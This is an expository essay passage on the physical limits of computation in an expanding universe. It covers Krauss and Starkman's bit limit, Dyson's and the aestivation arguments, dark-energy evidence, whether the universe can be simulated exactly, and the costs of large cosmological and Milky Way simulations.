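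The second factor of eight appears to be a mistake. Krauss and Starkman account for matter thinning out as space expands but leave out the matching growth in the volume of each region. The mass of a region stays the same, and averaging the formula above over that mass gives a loss factor of about 2.7. The collected share is then 17/8 − 3 ln 2, or about 1/22, nearly three times their figure. They also estimate that allowing for today's mixture of matter and dark energy would roughly double the energy. Neither change matters much for a limit that spans 120 powers of ten.

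### A limit for all future time

To turn energy into bits, Krauss and Starkman needed the lowest temperature at which a computer could run. Just as a black hole's horizon gives off faint radiation, so does the horizon of an accelerating universe, at a temperature of

T = ħH/2πk,

or about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. A computer can't cool below this without continually spending energy. At the Landauer limit, each bit then costs at least kT ln 2, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules. Dividing 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules by this cost gives their limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits, the total behind their 600-year limit on Moore's law. The corrected share of 1/22 would raise it to about 4 × 10¹²⁰.

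The information capacity of the horizon itself sets a looser limit. *Emergent biological principles and the computational properties of the universe* puts this capacity at about 10¹²² bits, by the same surface-area rule that applies to black holes. Krauss and Starkman's result is about two hundred times smaller, because it equals that capacity multiplied by matter's share of the universe's energy, about 0.3, and by 1/64. Even a memory that fits inside the horizon may be too large to use. *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* estimates that a non-quantum search could cover only about 10⁶¹ bits before most of a larger memory had receded out of reach.

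Krauss and Starkman also considered leaving the matter where it is. Each distant machine would compute on the spot and send home only its results, so no energy would be lost on the return journey. But a machine at a fraction x of the horizon distance must finish before its last message can no longer get through. It has

(1/H) ln[(1 − x)/x]

to work with, which is about 31 billion years at a tenth of the way to the horizon, 15 billion at a quarter and nothing at half. Using the Margolus–Levitin bound for the machines' speed, Krauss and Starkman found that a network of this kind could process only about a sixth as many bits as a single computer at home, which can take as long as it likes.

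The limit on the central computer depends on the assumption that processing each bit releases heat. Reversible logic would weaken this limit, as it would the ceilings on solar power, although correcting errors would still eventually use up a finite energy supply. Krauss and Starkman obtained the same number by calculating how many bits the collected energy could store at the horizon temperature, and reversible logic would not increase that storage capacity.

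A reader commenting on *Moore's Law*, a blog post about the paper, suggests another loophole, that a civilisation able to convert so much matter might change the expansion of space. Sandberg and colleagues think this unlikely because any change would start in one place and spread no faster than light, and because releasing even a little of the dark energy could be catastrophic.

### Dyson's case for endless computation

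Before astronomers discovered in 1998 that the expansion of space was accelerating, a finite limit on future computing seemed avoidable. In *Time Without End* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that life could think forever on a finite store of energy in a universe that kept expanding and cooling. He assumed that a creature's structure matters more than its material, and that life could continue at ever lower temperatures.

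In Dyson's model, a creature at temperature T thinks at a speed proportional to T and uses power proportional to T². As it cools, it thinks more slowly but gets more thought from each joule. Its ability to radiate waste heat falls faster than its power use, as T³, so it would eventually overheat if it stayed awake. Dyson's solution was for the creature to hibernate, waking for a fraction of the time proportional to T and radiating heat while it sleeps.

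Suppose it lowers its temperature in proportion to t^(−p). Then

total thought ∝ ∫ T² dt = ∫ t^(−2p) dt

total energy ∝ ∫ T³ dt = ∫ t^(−3p) dt.

If p is greater than 1/3 but no more than 1/2, the first integral grows without limit and the second stays finite. With p = 0.4, for example, thought accumulates as t^0.2, which is slow but without limit. Dyson calculated that a society as complex as present humanity could survive indefinitely on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours. Distant societies could also stay in touch by radio. In a later interview, he said their messages would get slower and slower, but they would have unlimited time to wait.

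The accelerating expansion of space undermines both parts of this argument. The temperature of space stops falling at 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and from then on every thought requires a minimum amount of energy, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) adds that a creature as cold as its surroundings cannot get rid of its waste heat. Radio contact also fails, because galaxies that are not bound together by gravity eventually cross each other's horizons. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that our own small group of galaxies will be alone in about a hundred billion years.

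### Whether waiting pays

For their limit, Krauss and Starkman assume that the civilisation uses its energy once space has cooled to its final temperature. Space today is at 2.7 kelvin, where the same 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules would allow only about 10⁹⁰ erasures. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that the universe will take about 1.4 trillion years, a hundred times its present age, to cool to its final temperature.

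They suggest that this could explain why we see no aliens. Advanced civilisations may have gathered their resources early and then gone dormant until the universe is cold, because a joule will then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it does now. Converting the Earth's mass to energy then would allow more erasures than burning the whole observable universe today. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

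In their *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) object that the argument looks at only one place to put the unwanted entropy. It need not go into the background radiation. The universe is full of things that are far from equilibrium, such as hot stars near cold gas. An engine running on the temperature difference between two bodies can power the erasure and put the entropy into the colder one. This can continue until the two are equally warm. The number of bits it can erase is

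(S_max − S)/(k ln 2),

where S is the present entropy of the two bodies and S_max the most they could have with the same energy. The temperature of the sky does not appear in this formula, so nothing is gained by waiting.

Waiting helps only later, when a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference within it that could provide work. Its matter would then be uniformly warm under a slowly cooling sky. If it used the temperature difference a little at a time as the sky cooled, it would get almost nothing, because tiny differences provide hardly any work. If it waited until the end, the number of erasures it could perform would be inversely proportional to the final temperature. Sandberg and colleagues describe this gain, which a civilisation can still get after computing for ages if it has kept its entropy out of the background radiation.

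Bennett and colleagues have the stronger argument about the lack of signs of other civilisations, since a civilisation with work to do has no reason to sit idle now. They don't dispute that erasing information will eventually take less energy as the universe cools, and they caution that their model leaves out effects such as the thinning of the background radiation. Both sides also agree that a civilisation should take control of distant matter early. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilisation could multiply the mass of its supercluster, the large cluster of galaxies around it, by up to a few thousand if it brought in distant matter before the expansion of space carried that matter out of reach.

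A computer could not usefully run at the final temperature. A body that cold gives off heat so slowly that even one the size of a supercluster would need about 10¹⁷ years to shed the heat from erasing one bit. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic. At that temperature, a supercluster's worth of matter would allow about 10⁹³ erasures over more than 10⁴⁴ years. This is far below Krauss and Starkman's 10¹²⁰, partly because the estimate covers only one supercluster but mostly because the computer is warmer.

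### If dark energy weakens

The horizon and its temperature last for ever only if dark energy stays constant. Physics World's *Accelerating universe will limit technology*, a news report on Krauss and Starkman's paper, mentioned an alternative called quintessence, a form of dark energy that can change. Since 2024, astronomers have had some evidence that dark energy does change.

They describe dark energy by the ratio of its pressure to its density, w. A constant dark energy has w = −1. To test for change, they fit the formula

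w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a),

where a is the size of the universe compared with today, so that w₀ is the present value and wₐ measures the change. Much of the evidence comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona, which maps galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left a pattern of known size in the way galaxies are spread, and astronomers use it as a ruler to measure past expansion.

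According to *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026), DESI's 2025 data on 14 million galaxies, combined with data on supernovae and the cosmic background radiation, differed by 4.2σ from what constant dark energy would predict. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 40,000 times. Physicists usually require 5σ, a probability of less than one in a million, before they claim a discovery.

The case has since become weaker, mainly because astronomers recalibrated the supernovae. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), published in July, gives 3σ to 3.5σ for the same kind of combination. A new joint fit of DESI and the background radiation, without supernovae, gives 2.7σ. In August, *SPT-3G D1* (2026) reported less than 3σ with two of the three main supernova samples. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) found no significant change in DESI's data alone.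 Some astronomers are still persuaded, including Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, who says she is "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected (Schilling, *Dark energy could be fading*, 2026).

If the change is real, its direction affects how much computing is possible. Krauss and Starkman found that a w below −1 would make their limit much stricter, because expansion would speed up and the horizon would get hotter. At w = −1.2, distant machines computing early could do up to 10¹⁰ times as much as one computer at home. The new data instead suggest that w was below −1 in the distant past but is now above it and rising. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) combines DESI's galaxies with the full six years of the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project, and finds w₀ = −0.84 and wₐ = −0.53.

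Taken literally, the formula implies that the acceleration will end in about eleven billion years, when distances have grown by some 85 percent. But astronomers chose it as a simple summary of the past, and no theory justifies using it so far ahead. If the acceleration ended for good, there would be no permanent horizon and no lowest temperature. Krauss and Starkman's limit would no longer apply, and Dyson's strategy might work again. A civilisation could keep reaching new matter, but still no faster than light, so exponential growth would not return.

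Schilling also mentions a remote possibility that expansion will reverse and the universe collapse, which is the kind of ending that Tipler's theory requires.

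## Whether a computer inside the universe can simulate all of it exactly

Lloyd's totals for the universe, about 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits, are both an upper limit on past computing and a lower limit on what an exact simulation needs. Lloyd argues that the lower limit holds because the simulator must have at least as many bits as the system it simulates and perform at least as many operations as the system performs as it evolves.

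Under these two limits, a computer made of everything inside the horizon would have just enough memory for the copy and would take as long as the original. A computer with a tenth of the energy would need at least ten times as long. The whole solar system, turned into radiation as dense as the ultimate laptop, would take 3 × 10³¹ years to perform 10¹²⁰ operations. It would also hold only 4 × 10⁶¹ bits, too few by a factor of more than 10²⁸.

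The memory requirement could be somewhat lower. Lloyd counts the bits that the universe could hold at its maximum entropy, but the real universe has far less entropy. The cosmic background radiation, which has much of the entropy outside black holes, takes about two billion bits per cubic metre to specify, while Lloyd's method allows a trillion. In principle, a simulator that represented only the states the universe reaches could need several hundred times less memory.

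Black holes cancel this saving. The one at the centre of the Milky Way has a surface area of about 2 × 10²¹ square metres. At 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre, its exact state would take more than 10⁹⁰ bits, which is as much as Lloyd estimates all the matter in the universe can store. An exact simulation that included black holes would need the 10¹²⁰ bits of his higher estimate, which relies on gravitational memory that nobody knows how to use.

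### Quantum and classical computers

Lloyd's lower limit is for a quantum computer. An ordinary, or classical, computer would need far more memory because of how quantum states combine. A particle with two states can be in any combination of them, described by two complex numbers called amplitudes. A group of n such particles has 2ⁿ joint arrangements, and a general state of the group has a separate amplitude for each.

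A quantum computer never has to write these numbers down. Its operator prepares n quantum bits in the same joint state as the n particles, and the bits then carry the mixture physically, as the particles do. To move the state forward in time, the computer uses the fact that particles interact mostly with their neighbours. The system's energy operator H is then a sum of terms H₁ + … + Hₖ, each involving only a few particles. In a method that Lloyd published in 1996, the computer applies each term for a short time and repeats the whole round r times:

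e^(−iHt/ħ) ≈ (e^(−iH₁t/ħr) ⋯ e^(−iHₖt/ħr))^r.

The result is slightly wrong because the computer applies the terms one at a time, whereas in nature they all act at once. The error shrinks as the rounds get shorter. According to Lloyd, the computer needs no more quantum bits than the system has, and the number of operations grows in proportion to the time simulated.

The user can't read out everything the computer holds. Measuring n quantum bits yields only n ordinary bits and destroys the superposition, so the user has to run the simulation many times to estimate the probabilities of different outcomes.

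A classical computer has to store the amplitudes themselves. The table assumes 128 bits for each one.

| Two-state particles | Amplitudes | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 kilobytes |
| 30 | 10⁹ | 17 gigabytes |
| 50 | 10¹⁵ | 18 petabytes |
| 62 | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 6 × 10²⁰ bits, more than half of Lloyd's estimate for all computers in 2001 |
| 291 | 4 × 10⁸⁷ | 5 × 10⁸⁹ bits, half of Lloyd's total for the universe |
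| 300 | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 3 × 10⁹² bits, 260 times Lloyd's total |

Each doubling of memory therefore adds one particle. Going from all the computer memory of 2001 to all the memory of the universe takes 229 doublings, or 458 years at two years each. Over that time, the largest system whose general quantum state a classical computer could store would grow from 62 particles to 291. Even 10¹²⁰ bits could store the state of only 391 particles. The sealed litre of air from the earlier example would take 2 raised to the power 2.5 × 10²² amplitudes if each molecule had just two states.

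A classical computer can use less memory by taking more time. To find the probability of one outcome, it can go through all the paths that lead there one at a time and keep only a running total. But the number of paths grows exponentially. A sum with 2⁴⁰⁰ terms, at one erased bit per term, would exceed Krauss and Starkman's limit on all future computation.

### When classical shortcuts work

Many quantum systems are much easier to simulate than these figures suggest. If n particles are not entangled, each has its own state, and 2n amplitudes describe them completely. Physicists also have efficient methods for simulating weakly entangled particles.

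Another shortcut, quantum Monte Carlo, turns a quantum system at a fixed temperature into a classical model with one extra dimension. Each arrangement of the model has a numerical weight. If no weight is negative, a computer can treat the weights as probabilities and estimate the system's properties from a random sample of arrangements. In many systems, however, some weights are negative or complex, which leads to what physicists call the sign problem. The arrangements' contributions almost cancel, and the sample needed to estimate what remains generally grows exponentially with the size of the system.

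Rewriting the model in different variables sometimes removes the sign problem. Golan (2021) notes in *Geometric and computational aspects of chiral topological quantum matter* that many phases of matter have at least one model without it. Even then, the method calculates properties such as the energy at a given temperature and does not follow the particles step by step.

In *Quantized gravitational responses and the sign problem*, Ringel and Kovrizhin (2017) showed that in some materials no local rewriting can remove the sign problem. They studied a form of the fractional quantum Hall effect, which occurs in very thin, cold layers in a strong magnetic field. Waves in these layers carry heat along each edge in only one direction. "Gravitational" in the title refers to a mathematical link between this heat flow and how the system would respond to twisted or curved space.

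The proof is by contradiction. If a local rewriting had no negative weights, the operator that moves the model forward by one step would contain only real numbers. Every wave running one way along an edge would then have a partner running the other way on the same edge. These materials have no such partners, so the rewriting can't exist.

Ringel and Kovrizhin's proof covers only local methods for simulating bosons, which are particles that can share a state. Golan extended it to a broad class of related phases and to a widely used method for fermions, such as electrons.

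Popular articles reported the 2017 paper as proof that we don't live in a simulation, which the paper had not claimed. In *Because you asked*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives four reasons the paper doesn't support the headlines. The paper covers only one family of algorithms, and the headlines would need a proof about all of them. No such proof existed when he wrote, and finding one would also have settled P versus PSPACE, a famous problem in complexity theory that was still open. Even that proof would not rule out a simulation run on a quantum computer, or on a classical computer in another universe that spends a trillion years on each second of ours.

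A builder inside our universe doesn't have that last option, because time and energy are limited here. The exponential growth in required resources is then a serious obstacle, but only if the computer is classical. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, an online essay, repeats the misreading in a new form. It credits Ringel and Kovrizhin with proving that simulating a few hundred electrons would take more atoms than the observable universe contains. That claim comes from counting 2ⁿ amplitudes and is unrelated to their proof.

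### A simulator that contains itself

A computer that simulated the whole universe would also have to simulate itself. The simulated computer would run its own simulation, which would contain another computer, and so on without end. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation* (2022) concludes from this regress that nobody can simulate a universe from within, however powerful computers become.

David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, shows that the regress is not a contradiction. His paper *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024) relies on a theorem about programs that refer to themselves, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in the 1930s. The simplest example is a program that prints its own text. Programmers write it in two parts, a set of instructions and a stored copy of those instructions. The computer prints the stored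 copy twice, once as the instructions and once as the stored copy, so the output matches the whole program. The program therefore doesn't need to contain a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on.

Wolpert applies the same idea to a universe. Let w be the state of everything outside the computer and n the contents of its memory. A function g(t, w₀, n₀) gives the state of both at time t from their states at the start. Wolpert assumes that a program can calculate g and that the universe contains a computer able to run any program. It follows from Kleene's theorem that for any chosen time t there is a program n* for which

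output of n* on w₀ = g(t, w₀, n*).

The right-hand side is the state at time t of a universe whose computer started with n* in its memory. That is the universe where n* is running, so the program calculates the future of its own universe, including the computer it runs on.

A computer inside the universe cannot forecast the universe's exact state, because it cannot finish computing the state at time t until after t. If it finished by time t, its memory at that moment would have to contain a complete copy of itself as well as a description of everything outside the computer. The memory would have to be larger than itself, which is impossible.

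In one of Wolpert's examples, the computer copies the initial state of its surroundings, isolates itself from them and only counts until time t. It then calculates the state of the surroundings at time t. It can easily describe its own state at that time because it was only counting. Wolpert admits that this is a mild form of cheating. In a longer version, the computer calculates throughout. It works out the state of the whole universe at a first checkpoint, then at a second, when its memory already held part of the first calculation, and so on. These nested descriptions don't continue forever, because each describes an earlier moment than the one containing it, and the last describes the starting state.

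Each checkpoint adds another copy of the surroundings to the computer's memory. In Wolpert's model, that memory can grow without limit while the surroundings stay finite. In a universe with a fixed number of bits, and without compression, the computer would need more bits of memory than there are outside it, and much of that memory would have to be blank at the moment being simulated. With nine times as much memory as its surroundings, the computer could complete at most eight checkpoints.

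Wolpert doesn't ask whether our physics would permit such a computer. He also assumes that time passes in discrete steps, and he allows "universe" to mean a region or a simplified description of one, in which case the simulation would be only partial. The headline of Mapping Ignorance's article about his work, *Nothing prevents our universe from simulating the universe which is simulating it* (2026), is therefore too strong. Lloyd's limits on memory still apply, even though logic doesn't prevent self-simulation.

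Quantum mechanics may be another obstacle. Wolpert's examples start by copying the surroundings into memory, but no machine can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Wolpert leaves open whether this rules out exact self-simulation in a quantum universe.

He also concludes that people in a self-simulating universe would exist twice, with both versions equally real. McCabe would reject this. In *Universe creation on a computer*, he regards a simulation as only a physical process in the computer's components, so nobody could live inside one. The mathematics is valid under either view.

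### The argument from undecidability

A question is undecidable if no single procedure can answer it correctly in every case. Wolpert proves that no procedure can determine, for every possible universe, whether that universe can simulate itself. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that undecidability rules out any simulation of our universe, even from outside. Krauss and Starkman also calculated the limit on future computing.

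Their argument starts from the premise that a final theory of physics would be a formal system, with a language, a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems. Space and time would be among the things derived. They also assume that the system is consistent and can express ordinary arithmetic. This reasonably describes what many physicists hope for, although physicists usually write theories as equations to solve and seldom as axioms.

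Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any system of this kind leaves some true statements about whole numbers unprovable. Faizal and colleagues say that these statements correspond to physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. They assert this link without deriving it, and an unprovable truth about whole numbers need not describe anything in nature.

They also use two related theorems. Alfred Tarski proved that such a system can't define truth for its own sentences. Gregory Chaitin proved that it can't show that any particular string of symbols has a complexity above a certain level, where complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the string. Faizal and colleagues wrongly take this to mean that every sentence above a certain complexity is undecidable. The sentence "x = x" is easy to prove even if x is a random number with a million digits.

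As physical evidence, they cite proofs that some questions about quantum materials are undecidable, such as whether a material has an energy gap (a minimum energy needed to excite it) or whether it will settle into thermal equilibrium. These proofs are sound, but they apply to idealised materials of infinite size. For any finite piece, a computer could in principle calculate the energy levels by brute force. Wolpert adds that nobody can measure the undecidable properties in an experiment, so the proofs don't conflict with the idea that a computer can calculate everything we observe.

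The last part of the argument goes beyond known physics. Faizal and colleagues hold that every fact must have a sufficient reason. If no algorithm can supply the reason, they argue, nature must contain something non-algorithmic that does. They represent this with a "truth predicate", an addition to the formal system that certifies truths the system can't prove. They cite in support the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that human mathematicians can recognise truths that no program can prove. Many logicians reject that view. Faizal and colleagues conclude that our universe is "definitely not a simulation", because a simulation is algorithmic and would omit whatever the truth predicate contributes.

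If nature contains something that no algorithm can reproduce, it follows by definition that an algorithm can't reproduce all of nature. The earlier steps don't show that nature contains any such thing.

*Provability vs. Execution* (Redden, 2025) makes the most direct reply, using John Conway's Game of Life. In this game, each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. No procedure can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. This undecidability limits what people can prove about the game's unlimited future, but any laptop can still run the game, because each step requires only counting neighbours.

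On this view, undecidability would prevent simulation only if getting from one moment to the next required solving an undecidable problem. Redden points out that nobody has found a physical process that solves one. *Computation without a simulator*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that we should expect unprovable truths if the universe is a computation with nothing outside it.

Redden's reply defeats the argument as it stands. If physicists discovered a process that solved undecidable problems, ordinary computers could not simulate it. But engineers might be able to build it into a new kind of computer, as they already do with quantum effects.

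### Processes without a shortcut

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software designer, described a different limit, which he calls computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if nobody can find its outcome much faster than by working through every step. Kurzweil mentioned such processes in his 2002 talk. In *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), Max Tegmark lists Wolfram among those who explore the idea that the laws of physics are a classical computation, and describes Lloyd's version as a quantum one. A process could be irreducible whether the computation is classical or quantum.

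Two simple cellular automata show the difference. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and a rule produces the next row. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Starting from a single 1, this produces nested triangles, and a formula gives any cell in the billionth row without computing the rows before it. Under Rule 30, a cell takes the opposite value of its left neighbour if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1, and otherwise copies its left neighbour. Much of the resulting pattern looks random, and Wolfram conjectured that it has no such shortcut.

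A computer can still simulate an irreducible process, since working through the steps is the one method sure to succeed. Irreducibility also differs from undecidability. Undecidable questions can be about whether something will ever happen, and no procedure answers every question of that kind. Irreducibility is about the state of a process after a given number of steps, which a computer with enough time can always work out.

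A computer can still get ahead of an irreducible process if it completes each step sooner than nature does, which may be possible for a small system. A computer simulating the whole universe would have no faster hardware to use, because its own parts would be subject to the same limits as everything else. If the universe is irreducible, a clever program couldn't make up for the lack of speed.

### What is missing besides computing power

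An exact simulation needs exact laws, and physicists don't yet have a theory of quantum gravity. When Lloyd wrote in 2002, the well-established laws of particle physics reached back only to about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds after the Big Bang. Nobody can simulate anything earlier, or the inside of a black hole, without guessing at the laws. Lloyd expects quantum computers to be able to simulate quantum gravity efficiently once the theory exists, because they can simulate any theory that has local rules and is finite in each region. It isn't yet known whether quantum gravity is such a theory. He also leaves open how many extra bits and operations a computer would need to simulate even the known particles.

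Relativity raises a further difficulty, which Zuse had noticed in his own grid model. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues that a grid of bits can't reproduce the symmetries of relativity, under which the laws of physics are the same at any constant speed. Aaronson, in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, disagrees that continuous symmetries are a special obstacle. A quantum bit partly supports his view. It has only two distinguishable states, but it can represent the spin of an electron, which behaves the same way whichever direction we call up. Exact symmetry under changes of speed is harder, because in quantum theory it requires infinitely many states.

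The programmers would also need to know how the universe began. Measuring a single unknown quantum system can't reveal its complete state, because a measurement yields only part of the information and disturbs the rest. The programmers could instead start with a simple, nearly uniform early universe. But according to the leading theory, galaxies grew from random quantum variations in density, and a simple starting state doesn't determine which variations occurred. A quantum simulation would represent every possible outcome at once, and any single reading of it would almost certainly show a universe broadly like ours but with different galaxies in different places.

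Even with the laws of physics and the universe's initial state, a computer inside the universe could not forecast events on Earth exactly. To calculate what will happen here in a year, it would need the present state of everything within a light-year. Information from the edge of that region takes a year to arrive, and by then the events have happened. The same is true of a forecast one second ahead, which depends on everything within a light-second.

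As the universe ages, light also arrives from previously unseen regions, so an exact simulation of our future surroundings would depend on places now beyond the horizon. Even with probes travelling at almost the speed of light, a civilisation could explore and receive reports from less than 1 percent of the volume of the observable universe, and its programmers would have to guess the state of the rest.

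## What partial simulations can and cannot do

An exact simulation of the universe needs a computer at least as large as the universe, but a partial simulation can need far less computing power. Programmers can lower its resolution, restrict it to one region or period, or simplify the physics by using a formula in place of a process that would take too long to simulate.

Most simulations in use reduce computation in several of these ways. Lumina, which Chu (2026) describes in *Watch the universe emerge from the dark ages, with Lumina*, covers only the first two billion years after the Big Bang and shows how the earliest stars and galaxies could have formed.

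### The cost of finer detail

Suppose a programmer models the air in a cube 100 kilometres wide by dividing it into a million cells, each one kilometre across. Each cell has one temperature, one pressure and one wind velocity. If she halves the width of the cells, she needs eight times as many.

She must also take shorter time steps. The Courant–Friedrichs–Lewy condition limits each step to about the time a sound wave takes to cross one cell, because longer steps make the calculation unstable. Sound takes about 2.9 seconds to travel a kilometre and half as long to travel 500 metres, so the finer model needs twice as many steps. Because it also has eight times as many cells, it requires sixteen times as much computation.

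| Grid spacing | Cells | Steps per simulated hour | Cell updates per simulated hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 10⁶ | 1,200 | 1.2 × 10⁹ |
| 500 m | 8 × 10⁶ | 2,400 | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 250 m | 6.4 × 10⁷ | 4,900 | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 1 m | 10¹⁵ | 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10²¹ |

Making the grid k times finer takes k³ times the memory and k⁴ times the work. If computing power doubles every two years, programmers can halve the grid spacing every eight years. Going from one kilometre to one metre would take about 80 years.

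### The largest simulated universes

Cosmologists usually divide matter into "particles" instead of cells. Each particle represents a huge mass, and the computer calculates the forces on the particles and moves them forward step by step. Until recently, the largest runs included only gravity, because simulating gas as well takes at least ten to twenty times as much computation.

*Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* (Frontiere, Emberson and colleagues, 2025) describes Frontier-E, the first simulation of this size to include gas. It followed four trillion particles, half gas and half dark matter, in a cube 15.3 billion light-years wide. The run used 9,000 nodes, almost all of the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, for 196 hours. A gravity-only version took less than 12 hours.

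The program saves work by calculating the pull of distant matter on a coarse grid and computing forces between individual particles only at short range. It covers cosmic history in 625 main steps, which it divides into smaller steps, sometimes thousands, where matter is dense.

Stars, supernovae and the surroundings of black holes are much too small to appear in the simulation, so the program uses "subgrid" formulas for them. One formula turns dense gas into stars, and another adds the energy of exploding stars to the gas around them. The team adjusted the formulas in smaller simulations to match observations. *Modeling Galaxy Formation in Cosmological Simulations with CRK-HACC* (2025) describes the formulas and lists the observed numbers of galaxies of different masses as a target. A match between Frontier-E and those numbers is therefore not independent evidence that its physics is correct.

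In July 2026, *OpenCosmo* (2026) still listed Frontier-E as the largest simulation that includes gas. In October, Argonne National Laboratory announced two larger simulations that model only gravity, both run on its own machine, in *Argonne’s Aurora supercomputer powers two of the largest cosmological simulations to date* (2026). Each followed 13.4 trillion dark-matter particles across 28.6 billion light-years, according to 科技日报 (*Science and Technology Daily*, 2026), and the work took about four days, including most of the analysis. The researchers are looking for slight departures from randomness in the initial distribution of matter, which could show what drove inflation, a very brief burst of expansion in the early universe. In a smaller volume, chance variations could hide such a faint signal.

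The table also includes Flagship 2, which astronomers use to prepare for data from the European space telescope Euclid. *Euclid preparation. Simulated galaxy catalogues for non-standard cosmological models* (2026) gives its details. The particle masses for the other runs follow from the average density of matter in the universe.

| Simulation | Machine | Width in billions of light-years | Particles | Mass of one particle, in Suns |
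|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship 2, gravity only | Piz Daint, Switzerland | 17.5 | 4.1 trillion | 1.5 billion |
| Frontier-E, with gas | Frontier | 15.3 | 4 trillion | 300 million (gas), 1.7 billion (dark matter) |
| Aurora runs, gravity only | Aurora | 28.6 | 13.4 trillion each | 2 billion |

The Aurora particles have the same mass as those in the gravity-only version of Frontier-E. The researchers used the extra computing power to cover nearly seven times the volume and left the resolution unchanged.

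One gas particle in Frontier-E represents about 3 × 10⁶⁵ atoms. Simulating each atom separately would multiply the computation by about 10⁸⁷, since the number of time steps also grows as the particles get smaller. Computing power would have to double 290 times, which would take 580 years at two years per doubling, and the simulated cube would still have less than 1 percent of the volume of the observable universe. The equations for a smooth gas would also stop working long before the particles were as small as atoms.

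Each Aurora run already covers about 6 percent of the volume of the observable universe. Simulating all of it at the same resolution would take about seventeen times as many particles, which is about four doublings, or eight years. A predicted date for simulating the universe therefore means little without a stated resolution.

### A galaxy star by star

A simulation of a single galaxy can be much more detailed with the same number of particles. *The First Star-by-star N-body/Hydrodynamics Simulation of Our Galaxy* (Hirashima, Harada and colleagues, 2025) modelled the Milky Way with 300 billion particles on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Each gas or star particle has three-quarters of the Sun's mass, and each dark matter particle has six times the Sun's mass. Earlier models that included gas used fewer than a billion particles for a galaxy this large.

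Supernovae had been the main obstacle. Gas near an exploding star is so hot and fast that a simulation this fine would need time steps of about 100 years, or ten million steps to cover a billion years. Only a few particles need such short steps, but the processors have to exchange data at every step, so most of the machine sits idle.

Hirashima and colleagues avoided the short steps by training a neural network on detailed simulations of single explosions. When a star is about to explode, the program copies the gas from a cube around it, roughly 200 light-years wide, to a separate processor, where the network predicts the gas's density, temperature and velocity 100,000 years later. Meanwhile, the main simulation continues in steps of 2,000 years as if the star had not exploded. After fifty steps, the program replaces the gas in the cube with the network's prediction.

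With this method, simulating a million years of a galaxy's history takes 2.78 hours, so a billion years would take about 116 days. Hirashima and colleagues estimate that a conventional program would be 113 times slower, but they scaled that figure up from a much smaller run. In a more direct comparison, their own program without the network needed time steps one-tenth as long. They also checked that the network gives about the same rates of star formation and gas outflow as conventional simulations. These tests don't show how well the network would handle an explosion in conditions unlike those it was trained on.

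The program also approximates gravity. Working out the pull between every pair of 300 billion particles would take about 10²³ calculations per step. The program instead treats distant groups of particles as single masses, which reduces the number to about 5 × 10¹⁵.

Gough (2026), in *AI Helps Three Powerful Supercomputers Simulate The Milky Way In Extraordinary Detail*, reports that a newer model has already broken the record with 5.4 trillion particles, eighteen times as many as before, and uses a new neural network for supernovae. Even a "star by star" simulation is still very coarse. A star particle in the 2025 model represents nearly 10⁵⁷ atoms as a single point, with no interior and no planets. The program also averages the properties of gas over about a hundred particles, so a cloud with the mass of the Sun is too small to appear.

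### The cost of human history

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a different kind of partial simulation, one that reproduces what people experience. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom 2003), he calls simulating the whole universe at the quantum level "obviously infeasible, unless radically new physics is discovered". He argues that a simulation of human history would need much less detail, only enough that the people in it don't notice anything wrong.

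Most of the cost would then come from simulating brains. Bostrom uses a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for one brain. The low figure is an extrapolation from the retina, whose function engineers had already reproduced, and the high one comes from the number of connections between nerve cells and how often the cells fire. The senses add little, since they deliver only about 10⁸ bits per second. His estimate for everyone who has ever lived is

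100 billion people × 50 years × 30 million seconds per year × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

He gives the result as 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, but the product is 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷. The slip doesn't affect his conclusion. He assumes that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second, so it would finish even the larger calculation in 15 millionths of a second.

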